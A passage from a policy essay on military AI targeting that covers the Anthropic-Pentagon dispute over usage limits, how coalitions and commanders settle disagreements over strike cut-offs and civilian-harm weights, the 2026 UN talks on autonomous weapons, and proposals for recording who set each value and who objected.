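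Companies know how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding how "these particular models behave", not from second-guessing military operations. That is a good reason to listen to a supplier about reliability, but not to defer to it on whether a country should have autonomous weapons, where a software company has no special expertise. A contract could separate the two questions by lifting the ban on autonomous use once a model had completed the 299 faultless trials needed to rule out a 1% error rate. The company would help design the trials, and the government would decide whether 1% was good enough.

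A company may also decline for moral reasons, as Anthropic partly did when it said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A moral refusal doesn't require expertise, but it does require the freedom not to sell. Lin's ruling protects the company's right to state such a refusal publicly, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it can still lose the business of every contractor that uses its model in defence work.

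"Lawful" cannot settle the matter for either side, because the law prohibits some uses but does not rank the rest. The law is also unclear in some cases. Suppose an agency buys phone-location records from several companies and has a model combine them into a profile of everyone who attended a protest. Each purchase may be legal, but whether combining the records is legal may be unclear until a court rules years later. Until then, the agency's own lawyers decide. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, yet it agreed to extra wording about purchased data, which suggests that "lawful" had left some doubt.

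### Whether removing a supplier's values leaves a neutral model

Removing ideological "tuning" would not necessarily make a model neutral, though Hegseth's objection to it suggests otherwise. Deleting a usage policy does not change the model's answers. Switching off a filter lets more answers through but does not change how the model ranks two plans. Retraining can change the ranking, but someone has to choose the new examples and decide which answers deserve a high rating.

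A model has biases even before its supplier adds any principles. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that language models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data". If most of the military history in that data presents bold attacks favourably, the model's plans may favour boldness even though nobody at the company intended it.

Some questions have no neutral answer. Suppose plan A takes a port in two days with 40 expected civilian deaths, and plan B takes it in four days with 10. If nothing else differs, recommending either plan implies a judgment about whether each day saved is worth 15 more deaths. The model could set out both plans and leave the choice to the commander, which is often best. Even then, it has selected two plans out of many and reported deaths and days but not, say, the number of homes destroyed.

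The demand for neutrality is more reasonable in narrower cases. Removing Claude's refusals at the public health agency made the model more useful without imposing a view on how to fight a war. Testers can also detect when a model gives different facts to supporters of different parties.

There is little direct evidence about how removing a supplier's values changes a model's military advice. The models in the crisis simulations disagreed about identical scenarios, but all of them still had their suppliers' training. To test whether a neutral model lies underneath that training, researchers could give one open-weight model to several teams and ask each to remove its refusals and moral guidance. They could then run the same few hundred plans through every version and calculate how many civilian deaths each accepts to save one day. If the underlying model were neutral, the numbers should be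 about the same. If they were 5, 15 and 40, each team would have replaced the supplier's values with others, perhaps unintentionally.

A government that wants its own values in a model therefore has to supply them, by writing the principles, choosing the people who rate the answers and testing the result. The January strategy, NSPM-11 and the October templates restrict what suppliers may put into a model or keep control of, but none of them requires the Pentagon to write down how its models should weigh a day's delay against civilian lives.

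## How disagreement over criteria is settled

If the Pentagon tried to write down how many civilian lives a day's delay is worth, its own officers would disagree about the number, and its allies would disagree even more. Better information would not end the argument, since the experts in the proportionality experiment saw the same facts and still gave very different answers. Armed forces still have to act, and they can let the senior officer decide, follow the most cautious party, combine everyone's answers by a formula, give each commander a separate setting, agree on wording that everyone can accept, or send contested cases back to a person.

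### Rank decides

Staff officers and lawyers give their views, the commander makes the decision, and everyone else carries it out. General Power settled several arguments over the nuclear war plan this way. This method is quick and leaves little doubt about who is responsible for the result.

When a commander settles a disagreement over criteria, the dissenting views usually go unrecorded. The log entry "cut-off 0.8, approved" would be the same whether all five members of a staff agreed or four of them wanted 0.95. If engineers later retrain the software on approved strikes, it learns the commander's view without any sign that others disagreed.

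Lawyers provide a partial check. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but the commander still makes the decision. In the scenario on The Cove where a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike, the lawyer has 30 of them. The article proposes a script of five questions, which leaves six seconds for each. One is whether the target would be lawful based only on evidence that does not come from the AI. Another is what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds. The answer to that question is worth recording because it may otherwise be lost if the lawyer's doubt is too small to stop the strike.

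Soldiers also have ways to object. They must refuse a clearly unlawful order, and they can complain to a more senior officer or an inspector general. These routes exist mainly for crimes and misconduct. They are poorly suited to an officer who thinks a lawful cut-off of 0.8 should be 0.9, because she isn't alleging wrongdoing.

Since 1971 the US State Department's Dissent Channel has let diplomats send objections to policy directly to senior staff, under rules that forbid retaliation. The protection has not always worked. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, lost his post after protesting in 1971 against US silence over killings in what is now Bangladesh. A similar channel for military AI would be too slow for a single strike, but it could handle objections to a labelling guide or a standing cut-off, which may stay in force for months.

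### The strictest view wins

No officer in a coalition has authority over all the member governments, and each government can attach national caveats, which limit what its own forces may do. In Afghanistan, for example, some NATO governments kept their troops out of the most dangerous provinces. Coalition air headquarters usually include a "red card" holder from each nation, an officer who can refuse a mission that would break that nation's law or policy.

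A red card can keep an ally's pilots out of a strike without protecting the people near the target. Suppose three allies would accept at most 0, 5 and 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a certain kind of target. If each ally can stop the strike altogether, the coalition's limit is 0. If each can only withhold its own aircraft, planners can pass the target to the third ally, so the limit is 20.

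The strongest ally may also keep some missions to itself. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, allied governments could object to targets, and France objected to several. But the United States planned stealth bomber missions on a separate, American-only schedule, so its allies could not object to them beforehand.

Shared software makes it harder to say whose limits apply. One strike might use American drone video, a German tanker aircraft and a British bomb. If each government would approve 90% of proposed targets, and their objections are unrelated, all three would approve about 73%. With ten governments, the share falls to about 35%. Real objections overlap, so the true figures would be higher, but each additional government would still reduce the number of targets that all of them approve.

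The speed of targeting is a further difficulty. If a coalition generated 5,000 targets a day, as Maven reportedly can, spending one minute on each would take 83 hours, so a government would need seven red card holders working 12-hour shifts. It could instead enter its limits in the software, which would check each target against the rules of every nation involved. The government would then have to state those limits exactly and show them to allies, although governments often keep their rules of engagement secret.

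The strictest rule is also hard to identify when inaction can kill people. For example, a missile may be heading for an allied town, and debris from intercepting it may fall on a village. If one government forbids firing over the village and another forbids leaving the town undefended, both rules are strict, but no plan satisfies both.

### Pooling the answers

Pooling means combining answers by a formula. Machine-learning teams often pool labels by having several annotators mark the same picture and training the software on the majority answer. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call the pickup truck with four armed men military, and 40% would call it civilian. A majority of three annotators will choose "military" about 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will choose it about 85% of the time. Using more annotators makes the label more stable, but it does not reduce the disagreement, which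 the training data do not show.

With numbers, the choice of formula can matter more than anyone's answer. The three allies' limits of 0, 5 and 20 give very different results:

| Rule | Limit on expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 |
| Median (the middle answer) | 5 |
| Mean (the average) | 8.3 |

If three allies want limits of 0, 5 and 20, the mean is a limit that none of them proposed, and an ally can shift it by exaggerating. The ally that wants 20 can get exactly 20 by claiming to want 55, because 0, 5 and 55 average 20. The same claim would leave the median at 5, so the median is the better choice among allies who may bargain. The ally that wants 0 still loses, however. Its government may accept that if 0 is only a preference, but it cannot if its lawyers believe that the law requires 0 for that kind of strike.

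Plans are harder to pool than numbers, because they do not lie on a single line from less to more. Suppose three officers rank plans A, B and C:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | A | B | C |
| Officer 2 | B | C | A |
| Officer 3 | C | A | B |

Officers 1 and 3 prefer plan A to plan B. Officers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and officers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a cycle that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785.

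The order of the votes then decides the result. If the staff first vote on A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The officer who writes the agenda can therefore determine which plan wins, and so can a programmer whose software compares plans in the order they appear in a file.

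Such cycles may be uncommon. If three officers ranked three plans at random, a cycle would appear one time in 18, and officers who share training and doctrine probably agree more often than random rankings would.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond this way of voting. Suppose there are at least three plans, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow set three further conditions:

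- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two, whatever they think of C.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

No rule can meet all of these conditions.

The theorem shows that each rule breaks a condition for at least some sets of rankings, not that cycles are common or that every vote is arbitrary. The allies' vote on limits avoids the problem if each ally prefers limits closer to its own, because 5 then beats any other limit in a majority vote and no cycle can occur. Adding numerical scores also avoids it, because scores contain more information than rankings. But adding one officer's points to another's assumes that a point means the same to both, which is itself a judgement about weights.

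If the commander's ranking always prevails, the rule meets every condition of Arrow's impossibility theorem except the ban on dictatorship, which armies give up on purpose, so the theorem doesn't count against command by rank. It is more useful for software that ranks plans separately by speed, civilian harm and ammunition. If the software has only those three rankings and no weights, no method of merging them can meet all the theorem's conditions.

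### A separate setting for each commander

Software can store each commander's values and load them when that commander takes charge. The medical profiles in the In the Moment program work this way, and coalitions have long done this manually by having each nation's pilots follow that nation's rules of engagement. Commanders don't have to agree on the values, and each value is attributed to a named person.

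Different cut-offs cause problems at the boundaries between sectors. A lorry with a score of 0.85 is safe in a sector where the cut-off is 0.9 but becomes a target when it crosses into one where the cut-off is 0.8, and the driver cannot know this. Commanders can also exploit the difference by passing a doubtful target to a neighbour with a lower cut-off, just as planners can give one ally a target that another has refused. To prevent this, the software would have to record the refusal with the target and show it to the next commander.

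More settings also require more testing. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes 299 faultless trials for one setting, 897 for three, and 9,568 if each of NATO's 32 members has its own. Testers could avoid most of these trials by testing only the lowest cut-off, because a higher one should let through fewer wrong targets. But they would not then know how many real targets the software misses when a cautious commander raises the cut-off.

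### Words that everyone can sign

Parties who cannot agree on a specific number can still agree on general wording. The Cove quotes the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An engineer cannot work out from any of these phrases how many seconds an operator should get to stop an attack, but must still enter a number.

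In the article's 90-second scenario, the Australian commander asks the lawyer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. According to the article, Australian commanders deployed with allies in practice work to whatever standard the ally has built into the tool, so the ally's engineers have in effect chosen Australia's standard.

Vague wording can be reasonably defended because it can outlast the technology it was written for, and because states that would never agree to a numerical threshold today may adopt similar practices over time. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks on autonomous weapons, Ukraine's delegate argues that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy. The delegate adds that states must choose this strategy knowingly, because some could use the gap to act against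 the spirit of the law.

### Returning contested cases to a person

Software can also use disagreement to identify the cases that a person should decide. It tests each case against every party's criteria, acts on the answer if they all give the same one, and otherwise refers the case to a named person. If the parties' cut-offs for classifying a vehicle as a target are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, they all agree that a vehicle scoring 0.97 is a target and that one scoring 0.6 is not. Only a score between the lowest and highest cut-offs, such as 0.85, needs a person's decision, because the parties would classify the vehicle differently.

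Referring disputed cases to an officer takes time. Suppose the software assesses 100 vehicles an hour and the officer needs four minutes for each referral. If the parties' settings disagree on 10 vehicles, she has 40 minutes of work in the hour. If they disagree on 20, she has 80 minutes of work, and 30 cases are waiting after six hours, enough for another two hours. She will probably start to decide faster, and the referral can become a formality, as Rumsfeld's approvals in 2003 may have been.

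The Cove recommends approval by a second officer and suggests setting a maximum delay for it in advance. Somebody then has to decide what happens if that time runs out without a reply. A strike on a building should normally not go ahead, but a ship may have to fire at a missile that is seconds away. Singapore's delegate argued similarly at the UN talks that people could not meaningfully intervene against air threats that arrive within seconds.

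Settings can agree and still be wrong. Because its listing was outdated, the school in Minab could have passed all three cut-offs without a referral.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block new limits on autonomous weapons. This favours the least cautious government, whereas a veto in a coalition headquarters favours the most cautious ally because it stops a strike.

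From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a draft known as the rolling text. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 39 parties and three observer states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Sixteen of the 39 were NATO members, including France and Germany. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join the statement. The campaign group Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain did not join either, although it repeatedly describes the CCW as its preferred forum.

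Such phrases are easily confused. The Cove describes the statement as a call for "meaningful human control", but the 42 states endorsed "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Support grew to more than 70 states during the March 2026 session, according to the peace organisation WILPF. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments there to oppose the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits.

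The main military powers disagreed. The positions below come from the September 2026 session, the preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and news reports of the conference in November.

| State | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Wanted more detailed work on how existing law applies; opposed a commitment to binding rules |
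| Russia | Saw no convincing case for new limits; wanted each state to choose its own form of human control |
| China | Wanted human control at the core of the text; objected to listing limits on duration and area |
| India | Wanted talks to continue without stigmatising the technology |
| Israel | Considered existing law sufficient and control measures optional |
| Britain | Wanted to build on the agreed text inside the CCW |
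| France | Could support negotiations, but was ready to accept less |

Much of the September argument was about word order. The chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might let a machine control itself.

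Israel wanted the text to allow for judgement and control through measures taken before the weapon's use, such as its design and mission plan. Norway argued that people must be able to act on a new judgement when the law requires one. If a drone will search an area for 40 minutes and refugees arrive after 30, Norway's reading may require a data link or some other way to call the drone back, while Israel's may not. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, so even Norway's reading leaves engineers to decide how late that point may come.

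The chair got agreement partly by cutting disputed text. According to a United Nations transcript, he removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. A draft that week also dropped a reference to limiting how many attacks a weapon may make on its own. Denmark welcomed the cut, while Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted the reference restored.

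The chair did make parts of the definition more precise, putting on record that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have picked, such as one tank formation. If the system chooses from a class of targets, such as any tank in an area, it counts as autonomous. This distinction helps with the earlier puzzle of the scattered tanks, but leaves unclear when a scattered formation stops being the one that people picked.

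The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Shortly before, Turkey had stated for the United Nations record that it read the references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standard. Austria, which wanted much more, complained of late deletions and far-reaching changes by a few delegations. Both countries could accept the report because it did not settle their dispute.

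### The Review Conference and the limits of consensus

In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The Assembly can decide by majority, but its resolutions do not bind the states that vote against them. A 2025 vote shows how much wording matters even there. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, for keeping human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against, including at least four of the seven that have promised some form of human control themselves.

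The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Delegates argued overnight about a few words and finished after 4 a.m.

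States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but left open whether it will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because states have now agreed to produce an instrument instead of a list of its possible elements, but the same consensus rule will apply when they try to finish it.

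Some observers want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did for the treaties completed in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could be much stricter than one agreed within it, but it might bind few of the states that make the most advanced autonomous weapons.

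### What a treaty could fix

Constraints suit a treaty better than weights do. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. These limits reduce harm even when nobody outside the army knows the weapon's cut-off. If 5% of a weapon's attacks are mistakes, it will make an average of 0.5 mistakes before someone must authorise it again if it is limited to ten attacks, and 10 if it is limited to 200.

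A treaty could also ban certain targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These objects stay military, unlike a bus that may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren by the afternoon. The second rule would remove much of the labelling problem, since nobody would have to decide which pickup trucks count as military. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but negotiators had removed it by August.

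Even these constraints need numerical limits, which the drafts did not supply. The Red Cross told the September session that the measures set no maximum area or duration. Each state would still choose its own limits.

Weights are much harder to fix by treaty. States would have to agree how many civilian deaths the destruction of a radar can justify. Compliance would also be difficult to check because a weight, unlike a warhead, is a number in a file that staff could change after an inspector leaves. A treaty could more realistically require each state to record its weights, test their effects and name an official who answers for them.

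Any such treaty would also exclude many of the disputed systems. The December draft covered autonomous weapons, so it would normally not apply to Maven and Lavender, because people approve their target nominations, however quickly.

### Speed, traceability and who loses

| Method | Speed | Can others trace the decision? | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank decides | Seconds | Yes, but objections often vanish | Advisers who disagree |
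| Strictest view wins | Slow by hand, fast if the limits are in software | Yes, if allies disclose their refusals | Allies who want to act, and people the action would protect |
| Pooling | Fast once people have answered | Poorly, unless someone keeps the answers | The minority |
| Separate settings | Fast | Yes, for each commander | People in the sector with the loosest setting |
| Vague wording | Years to negotiate, no delay in battle | Poorly, because the real value is in the code | Parties absent when the engineer chooses |
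| Return to a person | Minutes for each case | Yes | Anyone who needs a quick decision |

People living near the target have no say in any of these methods and can lose under all of them. That is a reason to fix the legal constraints first, so that neither a vote nor a commander's setting can remove them. Within those constraints, it is usually best to let the most senior person choose the weight, because someone has to answer for it. Referral works well as a supplement when the contested cases are few and can wait.

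### Recording who set a value and who objected

The Cove proposes that units keep a record of each strike that began with an AI recommendation. The record would contain the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target, and a warning if the training data were doubtful. Larger formations would collect the records and use them to revise doctrine. The records would help investigators reconstruct a strike, but the proposal does not include recording who chose the cut-off or who argued against it.

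A fuller record would list each value's author, approver, date and reasons, along with any objector's preferred number. People could then check the objection. Suppose a commander set a cut-off of 0.9 and an adviser wanted 0.95. If 40 targets scored between the two, and later investigation found 12 were civilian, the error rate in that band was 30%. If the scores were calibrated, the expected rate would be between 5% and 10%. The adviser would have a strong case for raising the cut-off, and the engineers would know that the scores were wrong.

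US intelligence agencies already record dissent in their joint estimates, but a written objection helps only if the people who make the next decision read it. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The bureau was right, but the public version left out its name and reasoning, and the United States invaded the following March.

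Leaders can also use records to excuse themselves from responsibility. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* distinguishes traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output) from accountability (a person must answer for the consequences). It warns of a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation and procedure let leaders feel that a machine has authorised the violence. A long log with many signatures could have the same effect, so for each value the log should name one person who approved it, however many others advised.

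Commanders have reasons to resist such a log. Lawyers could use it against them, advisers might speak less freely, and an enemy who stole it would learn the cut-offs. An inspector outside the chain of command could keep the objections sealed and open them after an incident or at a fixed review. Superiors would have to order commanders to keep the log, since a commander who has just overruled four advisers has little reason to record their objections voluntarily.
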